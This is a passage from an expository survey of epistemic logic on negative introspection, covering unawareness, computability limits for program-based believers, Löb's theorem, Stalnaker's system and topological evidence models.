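Holliday gives a related argument against the belief version of plausibility. At the beginning of the Second World War, many people had never thought of nuclear weapons. They were therefore unaware of the possibility that a nuclear weapon would end the war without their believing that it would. This possibility has the form of a Moore sentence, so nobody can believe it. By necessitation, they then believed that they did not believe it. Plausibility therefore implies that they were aware of it after all.

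The models also get the psychology wrong. Axiom 5 fails at a world only if the agent considers possible another world where she believes p. At c, Watson considers it possible that there is a human intruder and that he knows there is one. That may describe someone who is unsure what he knows, but it is a strange way to represent someone who has never thought of an intruder.

An agent can also be unaware of something while satisfying axiom 5. In every state of one of Holliday's examples, Watson is aware only of m and neither knows nor believes anything except Ω. For every other event, the event that he does not believe it is Ω, which he believes. Negative introspection therefore holds, although he is unaware of the barking in every state. If we make him aware of all three states instead, his knowledge and beliefs stay the same, so awareness in this model cannot be defined in terms of knowledge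 and belief. In the original example, the event that he is unaware of the barking is also Ω, so he counts as knowing it. KU introspection thus fails, and this failure depends on treating the objects of knowledge as events.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo avoid that problem by giving each sentence a *topic* as well as a set of worlds. The topic of a complex sentence combines the topics of its parts. An agent is ignorant whether p if she considers both answers possible or does not grasp the topic of p. They adapt an example of Stalnaker's in which William III knows that England can avoid war with France but has no concept of nuclear war. Let p be the claim that England can avoid war with France, and q the claim that it can avoid nuclear war with France. Then p is logically equivalent to p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), but William cannot grasp the topic of the longer sentence, so he is ignorant whether it is true even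 though he is not ignorant whether p.

In this semantics, "the agent is ignorant whether p" has the same topic as p. So an agent who does not grasp p is also ignorant whether she is ignorant of it. This holds for any accessibility relation, even a Euclidean one.

Deleting axiom 5 is therefore not enough to model unawareness, and we may not need to give up the whole axiom if we model awareness separately. Holliday's main examples satisfy ¬Bp ∧ A¬Bp → K¬Bp, which is strong negative introspection restricted to what the agent has in mind. If she lacks a belief and is aware of the proposition that she lacks it, she knows that she lacks it.

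## Believers that are computer programs

An agent can understand a sentence and still be unable to tell that she does not believe it. Suppose she believes exactly the sentences that a computer program will eventually derive from some axioms. If the program has not derived p after a week, it may derive p next year or never. Unless she can tell which, she cannot work out that she does not believe p.

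### Sets that a program can list

A set is *recursively enumerable* if some program can list its members so that each one eventually appears, even if the list never ends. A set is *decidable* if some program can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given item belongs to it. The formal definitions use the simple abstract computing devices that Alan Turing introduced in 1936–7, but any ordinary programming language gives the same results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes these devices.

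The set of even numbers is decidable, while the set of programs that eventually halt is recursively enumerable but not decidable. A procedure can list the halting programs by running the first program for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on, writing down each program when it halts. But a program that is still running may halt later, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether it will.

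If one program can list a set and another can list everything outside it, the set is decidable. You can find out whether an item belongs to the set by running both programs until the item appears on one of the lists.

### Why the program cannot satisfy axiom 5

Suppose that an agent's beliefs meet these conditions:

- A program can list the sentences she believes.
- Her beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them.
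- She believes the basic laws of arithmetic.
- If she believes p, she believes Bp. If she does not believe p, she believes ¬Bp.

These conditions cannot all hold.

1. Run the program that lists her beliefs. Whenever a sentence of the form ¬Bp appears, write p on a second list.
2. If she does not believe p, then by negative introspection she believes ¬Bp, so p gets onto the second list.
3. If she does believe p, then by positive introspection she believes Bp. Since her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe ¬Bp, so p never gets onto the second list.
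4. The second list therefore contains exactly the sentences she does not believe, so the set of her beliefs is decidable.
5. But no consistent set of sentences that includes basic arithmetic and everything that follows from it is decidable. ∎

Step 5 is a standard result. To see why it holds, suppose some program could decide what she believes. Then we could write a program Q that outputs 1 if she believes the sentence "Q outputs 0", and outputs 0 if she doesn't. Basic arithmetic is enough to prove what a halting program outputs. So if she believes that Q outputs 0, she also believes that it outputs 1, and her beliefs are inconsistent. If she doesn't believe that Q outputs 0, then Q does output 0, so she believes it after all.

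In *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, Lederman credits the result to a 1991 note by Vann McGee and to the first proposition in a 1994 paper by Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson. Bacharach and Mongin (1994) summarise that paper in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*. Shin and Williamson assume that a Turing machine's knowledge is recursively enumerable and that the machine starts from some facts together with some logic and mathematics, including arithmetic. It knows whatever follows from what it knows, and if it can prove something, it can prove that it can prove it. They identify S4, which lacks axiom 5, as the logic of such knowledge.

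In step 3, positive introspection ensures that the agent is right whenever she believes that she does not believe something. Without it, a program could start from arithmetic and add ¬Bp for every sentence p, including the ones it derives. Its beliefs would be consistent and would satisfy negative introspection, but for every p it believes, it would falsely believe that it does not believe p. Lederman's one-sentence statement of the result does not mention positive introspection. Axiom 5c would work just as well, since it directly rules out believing both p and ¬Bp.

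This objection to axiom 5 differs from the usual complaint that logicians give their agents too much time and memory. A program that runs forever can list every consequence of its axioms, and is logically omniscient in that sense, but no amount of extra time would give it negative introspection. A defender of KD45 can reply that an ideal agent need not be a program, but the agent would then need powers that unlimited time and memory would not supply. Lederman thinks it plausible that even an idealised rational agent's certainties should be recursively enumerable.

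*Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* gives a version that does not need arithmetic. Its example is an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of some undecidable logic. If she could always tell when she does not believe a sentence, she could tell when a sentence is not a theorem, and so could decide the logic. The paper concludes that negative introspection cannot be algorithmic.

### Why positive introspection is easier

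Whenever a program derives p, it can add Bp to its list, and a program can still produce the resulting list. If the agent believes p, the program will find a derivation of p after a finite time. If she does not believe p, no stage of the search shows this.

Provability in arithmetic shows the same difference. Let Bp mean "p is provable". If p has a proof, arithmetic can check the proof, so it is also provable that p is provable. But negative introspection fails for every unprovable sentence. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that proved even one sentence unprovable would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot do that.

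### Löb's theorem

KD4 seems to describe a program that derives consistent beliefs and records each of them, but it has its own problem when sentences can refer to themselves. Arithmetic makes this possible because we can give every sentence a code number and then construct sentences about their own numbers. If B can apply to sentences through their numbers, then for any p there is a sentence L that is provably equivalent to BL → p. In words, L is "if I believe this sentence, then p".

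Martin Löb used such sentences in 1955 to prove a theorem about provability, and Raymond Smullyan later applied it to belief:

B(Bp → p) → Bp

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the derivation, which uses only axioms K and 4, necessitation and the sentence L. Suppose the agent believes Bp → p.

1. Since L implies BL → p, necessitation and axiom K give BL → B(BL → p), and therefore BL → (BBL → Bp).
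2. By axiom 4, BL implies BBL. So BL → Bp is a theorem.
3. By necessitation, she believes BL → Bp. She also believes Bp → p, so she believes BL → p.
4. BL → p is equivalent to L, so she believes L. By step 2, she believes p. ∎

An agent who satisfies Löb's theorem believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only when she believes p. Smullyan called such agents modest. A KD45 agent is conceited, meaning that she believes this conditional for every p. If she were also capable of self-reference, Löb's theorem would apply to her and she would believe everything.

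KD4 does not include conceit, but it is still inconsistent if its language contains sentences like L. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Axiom D gives ¬B⊥, so B⊥ → ⊥ is a theorem. The agent believes this theorem by necessitation, and Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, which contradicts D.

One could forbid such sentences, but Ahrenbach objects that people can reason about them and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well. Bolander's *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003) explains why designers might want an artificial agent to reason about itself. The agent may need to work out what information it lacks before it can carry out a task, or to predict an opponent who is trying to predict it.

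Ahrenbach also points out that logicians often define common knowledge by a formula that refers to itself. When p is common knowledge, p is true and everyone knows that p is common knowledge. But this self-reference is harmless, because the formula does not make anything depend on its own negation. The models in the first section allow common belief among KD45 agents without any contradiction.

Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason found contradictions in theories that treat knowledge and belief as predicates of sentences, and many researchers turned to modal operators instead. Perlis shows in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that modal logics are just as prone to contradiction once they can express the same self-reference.

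### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach's solution is to give up both introspection axioms for belief. The resulting logic has separate operators for belief and knowledge:

| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Consistency of belief | Bp → ¬B¬p |
| Truth of knowledge | Kp → p |
| Knowledge implies belief | Kp → Bp |
| Reasonable belief | Bp → ¬B¬Kp |

Axiom K and necessitation hold for both operators. "Reasonable belief" means that if the agent believes p, she does not believe that she doesn't know p. Under the stronger principle Bp → BKp, she would believe that she knows p whenever she believes p. This would also restore axiom 4, because she believes that she believes whatever she knows. In a weaker variant of the logic, Ahrenbach replaces reasonable belief with Bp → ¬K¬Kp.

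Ahrenbach gives small models in which axiom 4 and Löb's theorem fail, so the new logic proves neither. However, avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough to avoid contradiction. Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* discusses the Knower paradox, which does not need axiom 4. The paradox uses a sentence G that is equivalent to ¬KG, "I do not know this sentence".

1. If the agent knows G, then G is true, so she does not know it. Hence she does not know G.
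2. But that is what G means, so G is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove G, so by necessitation she knows it, which contradicts step 1. ∎

The paradox uses only truth, necessitation and the sentence G. Both of Ahrenbach's logics have truth and necessitation for knowledge, so both become inconsistent when we add G.

The belief operator in the main version has the same problem. Since knowledge implies belief, an agent who believes that she does not believe p also believes that she does not know p. Reasonable belief then implies that she does not believe p. This is axiom 5c, B¬Bp → ¬Bp. (Ahrenbach has to leave out axiom 5 because 5 and 5c together imply axiom 4.) Now let H be the sentence "I do not believe this sentence", so that H is equivalent to ¬BH. If the agent believes H, she believes that she does not believe H, and by 5c she does not believe H. So ¬BH is a theorem, and so is H. By necessitation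 she believes H, which contradicts ¬BH.

To believe H is to believe H ∧ ¬BH, an omissive Moore sentence, as in Moore's paradox. Any logic that forbids such beliefs proves that the agent does not believe H, and so proves H. By necessitation, it also proves that she believes H, which is a contradiction. Even K5c, the weakest extension of KD that passes Moore's test, therefore cannot accommodate H.

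KD can accommodate it. In Yamada's model with two worlds that see only each other, p is equivalent to ¬Bp at both. But this is also the model in which the agent has a Moorean belief. So weakening the introspection axioms further would not help much, because that would allow the agent to have beliefs that those axioms were supposed to exclude.

The remaining options are to restrict which sentences the axioms apply to, or to restrict necessitation. Bolander's approach, which is related to the first option, uses graphs of how the truth of each sentence depends on other sentences to find consistent introspective theories.

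### True principles that the agent does not believe

If we drop necessitation, an agent's beliefs can be consistent, as axiom D requires, without her believing that they are.

Ahrenbach considers giving up axiom D but thinks that the logic would then merely describe the psychology of agents who sometimes contradict themselves. That seems wrong, because an agent can be consistent even if her logic does not prove it. Ahrenbach himself mentions programs that use Löb's theorem to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. The programs can prove that if they can prove that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove that both cooperate, so they do.

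Schwarz derives a similar limit on belief without assuming that the beliefs are true. Suppose a program can list an agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with arithmetic. Then the arithmetical formula for "no contradiction follows from my beliefs" does not follow from them. Schwarz sketches a proof that positive introspection can replace the assumption that a program can list the beliefs. A reader objected that someone might believe the ordinary-language claim that her mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing this formula, and Schwarz accepted that this is a gap in the argument.

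Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a machine whose knowledge is true although the machine does not know that it is. Number all programs. The construction then works as follows:

1. For each number n, take a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, logical reasoning about knowledge, positive introspection, and the statement that program n lists exactly what the machine knows. For each axiom, include the statement that the machine knows it.
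2. A mechanical procedure can turn any n into a program that lists everything that follows from the axioms for n.
3. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, there is some n for which program n itself lists exactly what follows from the axioms for n.
4. Let the machine know exactly those consequences. The statement that program n lists what the machine knows is then true.

The other axioms are true as well, so everything the machine knows is true. The machine also has positive introspection, because anything it knows follows from finitely many axioms, and it knows that it knows each of those axioms and that they have this consequence.

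Alexander has to leave the principle Kp → p out of the axioms, because William Reinhardt had already proved that a machine cannot know its own code if it also knows that its knowledge is true. A machine that knows its code can form sentences like L about its own knowledge, so by Löb's theorem, if it knew Kp → p for every p, it would know everything, including contradictions.

There is a trade-off between a machine knowing that its knowledge is true and knowing its own code. T. J. Carlson proved that a machine can know that its knowledge is true and that some program lists what it knows, as long as it does not know which program. Alexander reports that when there are several machines, each can know the exact code of every other machine and know that some of the others are truthful. The machines have to be arranged in an order without infinite descending chains, and each can know the truthfulness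 only of those below it.

Alexander's machine knows its own code but fails negative introspection completely, because there is no sentence that it knows it does not know. Suppose it knew that it did not know some sentence p. It knows that if it knew a contradiction, it would know everything, including p. So it would know that it did not know any contradiction, and by Löb's theorem it would then know a contradiction. This is impossible, since everything it knows is true.

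### When a failed search is enough

These results do not apply to every program. *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* mentions a database that stores finitely many facts. If a query does not find a fact, the database can correctly report that the fact is not there. This example contradicts the paper's conclusion that negative introspection is "unacceptable across the board".

A program can reason perfectly and satisfy KD45 if its language is simple enough. Suppose it starts with a finite, consistent list of beliefs built from finitely many basic sentences, using only "and", "or" and "not". It can go through all the combinations of truth values and keep those compatible with its beliefs. The combinations it keeps form the cluster of a KD45 model, so the program can work out whether it believes any given sentence, including sentences about its own beliefs. Reasoning in KD4 is harder than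 in KD45 for languages of this kind. Once the agent's beliefs include arithmetic, a program can still have positive introspection, but not together with negative introspection.

A time limit also makes it easy to check that a program does not believe something. Suppose a program counts as believing p only if it derives p within a million steps. It can search for a million steps and, if it has not derived p, report that it does not believe p. But the report comes too late to count as a belief under the same limit, so the program needs a longer limit for beliefs about its beliefs. Such a program will also miss many consequences of what it believes.

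The results also do not apply to knowledge that an agent does not compute. Halpern, Moses and Vardi explain in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that in the standard models of multi-agent systems, a system's designer ascribes knowledge to the agents. For example, a designer may count a processor as knowing p if p is true in every state where the processor's memory has its current contents. Grouping states by memory contents partitions them, so axiom 5 holds even if no program could list what the processor knows.

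A program's beliefs could also change over time and come in degrees. A program could assume that it does not believe p and withdraw that assumption if it later derives p. It would eventually be right about whether it believes each sentence, but it might never know when it had reached its final answer. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a more sophisticated reasoner, which gives sentences probabilities and revises them each day. Over time it becomes nearly certain whether its probability for p is above or below 70%, provided the probability is not too close to 70%. Some sentences mean "on day n, my probability for this sentence will be less than 80%". The reasoner's probabilities for these converge to 80%, and get so close that it is hard to tell whether they are slightly above or slightly below.

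## Belief defined through knowledge: Stalnaker's system

Most of the logics above either assume axiom 5 or leave it out. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, derives it from axioms about one agent's knowledge and belief, most of which connect the two. The axioms imply that her beliefs satisfy KD45, even though her knowledge does not satisfy negative introspection.

### The axioms

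Knowledge satisfies S4, so whatever the agent knows is true, and she knows that she knows it. Five more axioms concern belief:

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (D) | Bp → ¬B¬p | She does not believe both p and ¬p |
| Knowledge implies belief | Kp → Bp | She believes whatever she knows |
| Strong positive introspection | Bp → KBp | If she believes p, she knows that she does |
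| Strong negative introspection | ¬Bp → K¬Bp | If she does not believe p, she knows that she does not |
| Strong belief | Bp → BKp | If she believes p, she believes that she knows it |

Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018), in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, base the two introspection axioms on the familiar idea that an agent has direct access to what she believes but not to whether it is true, and knowledge requires truth. The earlier doubts about whether a rational agent can detect a missing belief are stronger here, because the negative introspection axiom requires her to know that she lacks the belief.

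The last axiom fits only a strong kind of belief. If Ann thinks her train will probably be on time, we would normally say she believes it, but she would not claim to know it. She therefore does not believe it in Stalnaker's sense, which is subjective certainty. If she has no doubt that it will be on time, she takes herself to know it. Klein and colleagues compare subjective certainty to what the logician Wolfgang Lenzen calls being convinced. They think there are many concepts of belief, each with its own logic.

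Bjorndahl and Özgün object that the axioms seem plausible only because we read "knowledge" in two ways. It can mean what the agent's current evidence establishes or what she could come to know from available evidence. Someone whose measurements rule out her being six feet or taller knows in the first sense that she is shorter than that. The distinction makes the strong belief axiom look doubtful. Someone who is certain of something may also be certain that good evidence for it exists, but it's less clear that she must be certain she already has that evidence. Bjorndahl and Özgün add a separate operator for knowability and interpret the resulting logic in spatial models.

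### Not knowing that one does not know

The axioms imply that the agent believes p exactly when she does not know that she does not know it:

Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp

The right-hand side is MKp, where M again stands for ¬K¬ ("for all she knows"). So she believes p when, for all she knows, she knows p.

1. Suppose Bp. Strong belief gives BKp, and D then gives ¬B¬Kp.
2. If she knew ¬Kp, she would believe it. So she does not know it, which means ¬K¬Kp.
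3. Conversely, suppose ¬Bp. Strong negative introspection gives K¬Bp.
4. By necessitation, she knows that if she does not believe p, she does not know it either. So K¬Kp. ∎

Klein and colleagues point out that the equivalence makes strong positive introspection redundant. Under the equivalence, strong belief becomes MKp → MKKp, and D applied to Kp becomes MKKp → KMKp. Together they give MKp → KMKp, which is Bp → KBp.

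D also becomes a principle about knowledge, MKp → KMp. Adding it to S4 gives S4.2, so the system proves more about knowledge than the S4 axioms alone do. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024), which formalizes the system in a program for checking proofs, states that the system's theorems about knowledge alone are exactly those of S4.2.

In models of S4.2, the knowledge relation is reflexive, transitive and *convergent*, meaning that for any two worlds accessible from w, some world is accessible from both. If there are finitely many worlds, all paths from w lead to a single final cluster, and the agent believes p at w exactly when p is true throughout that cluster.

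Klein and colleagues use a model with three worlds, here called x, y and z, to show that knowledge is more than true belief. The agent's knowledge leaves all three worlds open at x, y and z at y, and only z at z. The sentence p is true at x and z but false at y. She believes p at every world because p is true at z. Her belief is false at y and true at x, but she does not know p at x because her knowledge there does not rule out y.

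In the ozone model, the definition implies that the scientists are certain the ozone layer is disintegrating even when it is intact, because for all they know, they know that it is disintegrating. Geanakoplos, however, described them as unsure. To represent them that way, we have to drop strong negative introspection, since they would then lack a belief without knowing that they lack it.

The model of Watson with two possible intruders does not fit the system. When there is no noise, Watson cannot rule out that he knows a human has broken in, and he also cannot rule out that he knows the intruder is a dog. By the system's definition of belief, he would have to believe both, which contradicts D.

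Modica and Rustichini's formula for unawareness, ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp, also has a different meaning in Stalnaker's system, where it is equivalent to Bp ∧ ¬Kp. It describes someone like Holliday's defrauded investor, who is certain of something he does not know, rather than someone who has never thought of p.

### Why knowledge cannot satisfy axiom 5

Suppose Ann is certain that a painting is genuine, but it is a forgery. She does not know that it is genuine, because it isn't. If knowledge satisfied negative introspection, she would know, and therefore believe, that she does not know it. But by the strong belief axiom, she also believes that she does know it. Stalnaker concludes that she could not know of her own ignorance without having inconsistent beliefs. In slides for a talk, Gratzl, Klein and Roy (2015) give this as Stalnaker's reason for rejecting negative introspection as a requirement of rationality,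 since evidence can mislead a rational person.

The argument applies to anyone who believes p without knowing it, even if p is true:

1. Suppose Bp and ¬Kp.
2. Axiom 5 for knowledge gives K¬Kp, so B¬Kp.
3. Strong belief gives BKp, which contradicts D. ∎

So axiom 5 would turn every belief into knowledge, and nobody could believe anything false.

Wiśniewski (2025), in *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox*, reports Wiebe van der Hoek's 1993 result that the collapse requires all four principles used here: D, axiom 5 for knowledge, strong belief, and the principle that knowledge implies belief. Someone who wants to keep S5 for knowledge can therefore drop strong belief instead, as in the earlier two-world model of radical ignorance.

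Giving up axiom 5 does not always prevent the collapse. Wiśniewski derives it from a different principle, ¬p → K¬Kp, which holds whenever the knowledge relation is symmetric. If p is false, the agent knows, and so believes, that she does not know p. By D, she does not believe that she knows p. So BKp → p, which Wiśniewski calls doxastic arrogance because believing that one knows something would guarantee that it is true. By strong belief, it follows that Bp → p. Substituting Kp for p gives BKp → Kp, and by strong belief again, Bp → Kp. S4.2 does not contain Wiśniewski's principle, so Stalnaker's system avoids this version of the collapse too.

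### How negative introspection for belief depends on knowledge

Suppose we now treat Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp as a definition of belief and drop the other axioms about belief. We can still derive strong negative introspection, but only with the help of positive introspection for knowledge:

1. Suppose ¬Bp. By the definition, this is K¬Kp.
2. Positive introspection for knowledge gives KK¬Kp.
3. By the definition again, this is K¬Bp. ∎

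Whatever she knows she also believes, because Kq implies ¬K¬Kq when knowledge is true. So B¬Bp follows as well, and belief satisfies axiom 5.

Stalnaker accepted positive introspection for knowledge only provisionally. Anyone who rejects it, perhaps because of the argument from limited discrimination, must ask again whether belief satisfies negative introspection. Klein and colleagues answer this question for two formulations of the system. The *interaction version* consists of S4 and the five axioms in the table. The *definition version* consists of S4.2 and the definition of belief. The two versions have the same theorems, but this is no longer true when we remove positive introspection for knowledge from both.

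### The interaction version keeps KD45

In the interaction version, removing positive introspection for knowledge does not change the logic of belief. By strong negative introspection, an agent who does not believe p knows that she does not believe it, and so she believes that she does not believe it. Positive introspection for belief follows in the same way.

Her beliefs also remain closed under conjunction. Klein and colleagues prove this without using positive introspection for knowledge, and there is a short argument:

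1. Suppose Bp and Bq. From Bp, strong belief and the equivalence give MKKp.
2. From Bq, strong positive introspection gives KBq, so M(KKp ∧ Bq).
3. Consider a world where KKp and Bq are both true. Bq means that this world sees another where Kq is true, and Kp is true there as well. So at the first of these worlds, for all she knows, she knows p ∧ q. That is, B(p ∧ q) is true there.
4. So MB(p ∧ q). By strong negative introspection, if B(p ∧ q) were false, she would know that it was false. So B(p ∧ q) is true. ∎

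The logic of belief is no stronger than KD45 either. If Kp is defined as p ∧ Bp, all of Stalnaker's axioms are true in every KD45 model, so anything they prove about belief alone is already provable in KD45.

This result is less useful than it seems for someone who rejects positive introspection because of limited discrimination. In the earlier example, a tree is between 1 and 5 units tall, and an observer cannot tell neighbouring heights apart. If the tree is 1 unit tall, she knows that it is at most 2. By strong belief, she believes that she knows this. She would know it only if the tree were 1 unit tall, so she believes that it is 1 unit tall and, by strong belief again, that she knows it is. But there is no height at which she would know that the tree is 1 unit tall, so her beliefs are inconsistent. The interaction version has other models in which positive introspection for knowledge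 fails, but it excludes this one, the best-known example.

### The definition version loses both introspection axioms

The definition version does not have this problem with the tree. It requires only that the knowledge relation be reflexive and convergent, and the observer's relation is both. But her beliefs are no longer closed under conjunction. When the tree is 3 units tall, she considers it possible that it is 2 units tall, in which case she would know that it is at most 3, and possible that it is 4 units tall, in which case she would know that it is at least 3. So by the definition she believes both that it is at most 3 and that it is at least 3. She does not believe that it is exactly 3, because she would not know this at any height. Logicians call such a belief operator *non-normal*.

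Axiom 5 fails at height 5. At that height, the observer does not believe that the tree is less than 5 units tall, since she would not know it at either of the heights she considers possible. But she lacks this belief only at height 5, and she can never know that the tree is exactly 5 units tall. So she does not believe that she lacks the belief.

Positive introspection for belief can fail too, as in this model:

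| World | Knowledge leaves open | p | Kp | Bp | BBp | B¬Bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | true | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | 2, 3 | true | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | 3 | false | false | false | false | true |

At world 1 the agent knows p, and so believes it. She also believes that she does not believe p, because she considers world 2 possible, and at world 2 she knows that she does not believe p. In the earlier discussion of Moore's paradox, these two beliefs together implied a belief in p ∧ ¬Bp. Here they do not, because she can believe two sentences without believing their conjunction. The sentence p ∧ ¬Bp is true only at world 2, and she does not know it at any world, so she never believes it.

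### The infinite list of axioms

Klein and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for belief in the definition version. Necessitation and D remain. A weaker rule replaces the distribution axiom: if p → q is a theorem, so is Bp → Bq. For formulas in which no B occurs inside another, these principles are enough. Formulas about beliefs about beliefs require an infinite list of further axioms, arranged in levels. The simplest ones at the first three levels are:

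1. ¬B(p ∧ ¬Bp)
2. ¬B(p ∧ ¬[Bp ∧ ¬B(q ∧ ¬(p ∧ Bq))])
3. ¬B(p ∧ ¬[Bp ∧ ¬B(q ∧ ¬(p ∧ Bq ∧ ¬B(r ∧ ¬(q ∧ Br))))])

Under axiom 1, the agent never believes an omissive Moore sentence. The other axioms have the same form, but with a more demanding condition, shown in square brackets, in place of the simple belief in p. In axiom 2, the condition is that she believes p and does not believe "q, but either p is false or I do not believe q". Klein and colleagues interpret this condition as a kind of stability, meaning that she believes p and would still not believe a Moore sentence if we deleted the worlds where p is false.

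The axioms all hold because knowing p implies each of these conditions. Suppose the agent believed "p, but I do not meet the condition". Then, by the definition of belief, it would be compatible with what she knows that she knows this. But knowing it would involve knowing p, so she would meet the condition, and what she supposedly knew would be false.

She also cannot believe "p, but I do not know p", since nobody can know that. Stating this single principle requires the operator K. The axioms that mention only belief can replace knowledge only with conditions that knowledge implies, which helps explain why there are so many of these axioms.

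An agent without introspection therefore still faces limits on what she can believe about her own beliefs. Klein and colleagues suggest paying more attention to coherence requirements of this kind and less to whether agents have introspection. The first axiom is easier to defend than axiom 5 because it only forbids a belief, whereas axiom 5 requires the agent to have a belief about everything she does not believe. The third axiom's advantage over axiom 5 is less clear, because few people could apply it to their own beliefs.

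### Beliefs that no probability fits

Klein and colleagues' results allow belief in the interaction version to mean certainty, in the sense of probability 1, because KD45 is sound and complete for belief read that way. In their abstract, though, they write that neither notion of belief supports a probabilistic interpretation.

Belief in the definition version cannot be interpreted as probability 1, because the conjunction of two propositions with probability 1 also has probability 1. A more natural interpretation is that the agent believes every proposition whose probability exceeds some threshold above 1/2. Such beliefs need not be closed under conjunction, and they satisfy D because two propositions that are each more than 50% probable cannot be mutually exclusive.

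But the logic also allows beliefs that don't fit any probability threshold. Suppose 20 people apply for a job and the agent learns that the company will hire exactly two of them. The logic allows her to believe of each applicant that he or she will be hired. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, so D holds, and Klein and colleagues show that the rest of the infinite list holds too. The 20 probabilities must add up to 2, so at least one applicant has a 10% or lower chance of being hired. The agent believes that this person will be hired, but does not believe the opposite, which is at least 90% probable. With enough applicants for the two positions, these probabilities can get as close to 0% and 100% as we like.

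This shows that the axioms are too weak to describe belief above a threshold. The same weakness lets them accommodate the author in the preface paradox. They allow too much in the hiring case because D rules out only conflicts between two beliefs, and three or more beliefs can be inconsistent even when any two of them are compatible.

Klein and colleagues also reject the suggestion that belief in the definition version is the mental part of knowledge, meaning what remains of knowledge without the requirement of truth. If it were, true belief of this kind should behave like some ordinary kind of knowledge. But it is not closed under conjunction and satisfies neither introspection axiom.

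### Defining knowledge from belief

Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, ask the opposite question, whether an agent's beliefs can settle what she knows. They assume that belief satisfies KD45, that knowledge implies belief, and that Bp → KBp. They do not assume strong belief, so they can consider S5 knowledge without the collapse. They distinguish three kinds of definability:

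- Knowledge is *explicitly defined* if the logic proves Kp ↔ δ for some formula δ without K.
- It is *implicitly defined* if two models with the same worlds, valuation and belief relation must also agree about what the agent knows.
- It is *reducible* to belief if we can add some definition of K to the logic of belief and derive the whole logic, without proving anything new about belief alone.

Explicit definability is equivalent to the other two combined. Whether each of those holds depends on how much of axiom 5 we accept for knowledge. S4.4 is S4 plus a version of axiom 5 restricted to truths, p → (¬Kp → K¬Kp). It is stronger than S4.2 but weaker than S5.

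| Knowledge satisfies | Implicitly defined | Reducible | Explicitly defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | yes | no | no |
| S4.4 or a weaker logic | no | yes | no |

If knowledge satisfies S5, the belief relation determines the knowledge partition. Its cells are the brushes from the first section, each consisting of a cluster and all the worlds that see it. The agent believes whatever she knows, so every belief arrow stays within a cell and no brush is split between cells. She also knows what she believes, so her beliefs are the same throughout a cell, which therefore cannot contain two brushes.

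Yet no formula about belief alone can define what she knows. Halpern and colleagues prove this with three worlds. At the first world, only that world is compatible with her beliefs, while at the second and third, only the second is. All basic sentences, including p, are true at the first two worlds and false at the third. The same belief formulas are therefore true at the first two worlds. But she knows p only at the first, because the second shares a cell with the third, where she would believe p falsely. Whether she knows p depends on whether she could have believed it falsely, which no formula about her beliefs at a world can express.

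For S4.4 and weaker logics, knowledge can be defined as true belief (Kp ↔ p ∧ Bp). Everything these logics prove about knowledge also holds for true belief, including lucky guesses that the agent is certain of. Halpern and colleagues conclude that such logics fail to capture what distinguishes knowledge from true belief. If we also require axiom 5 for knowledge under this definition, false beliefs become impossible, so knowledge and belief coincide.

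They also use this result to question the usual argument against axiom 5. The argument is that an agent may fail to know p while believing that she knows it. If knowledge is just true belief, this only means that she believes p and p is false, so they call the argument hollow.

Their criticism partly applies to Stalnaker's axioms, which are all true when K means true belief, but the axioms do not require this reading. At x in the three-world model of S4.2, the agent truly believes p but does not know it, and she does not know that she does not know it. Axiom 5 therefore fails there even though she has no false belief about p, which S4.4 would not allow. Stalnaker's system allows true beliefs that are not knowledge, but it does not specify what more knowledge requires.

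## Topological models in which the axiom fails at boundaries

On one view, an agent knows p exactly when she has true evidence that establishes p. Topology, the mathematics of nearness and boundaries, makes this idea exact. In topological models, negative introspection fails only at the boundary of what the agent believes.

### Open sets as evidence

Suppose Ann measures the level of a river in metres above a flood mark, with negative numbers for levels below it. Her instrument has a margin of error, so she learns from a reading only that the level lies strictly between two numbers, such as 1.9 and 2.1. Better instruments give narrower intervals, but none gives a single number. Each real number is a possible level, and so a possible world. Her possible evidence consists of intervals without their endpoints and all unions of such intervals, which are the *open sets* of the real line.

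A *topological space* is a set of worlds with a family of open sets. The empty set and the set of all worlds must be open, and so must the overlap of any two open sets and the union of any number of them. *A Topological Approach to Full Belief* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2018) interprets open sets as pieces of evidence, so the overlap rule means that an agent can combine two pieces of evidence into one. A piece of evidence is true at the worlds it contains, and it supports a proposition A (a set of worlds) if it lies inside A.

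The *interior* of A, written Int A, is the largest open set inside A. The *closure* of A, written Cl A, contains a world if every open set around that world overlaps A. If A is the set of numbers from 1 up to but not including 2, its interior leaves out 1 and its closure adds 2. The *boundary* of A consists of the worlds in its closure but not in its interior, in this case 1 and 2.

The agent knows A at the worlds in Int A, where some true evidence supports A. If the river is exactly 1 metre above the mark, Ann does not know that it is at least 1 metre above, because every interval around 1 includes lower levels. Under this definition, Ann counts as having every true reading, however precise, so "knows" is closer in meaning to "could find out" than to "has found out".

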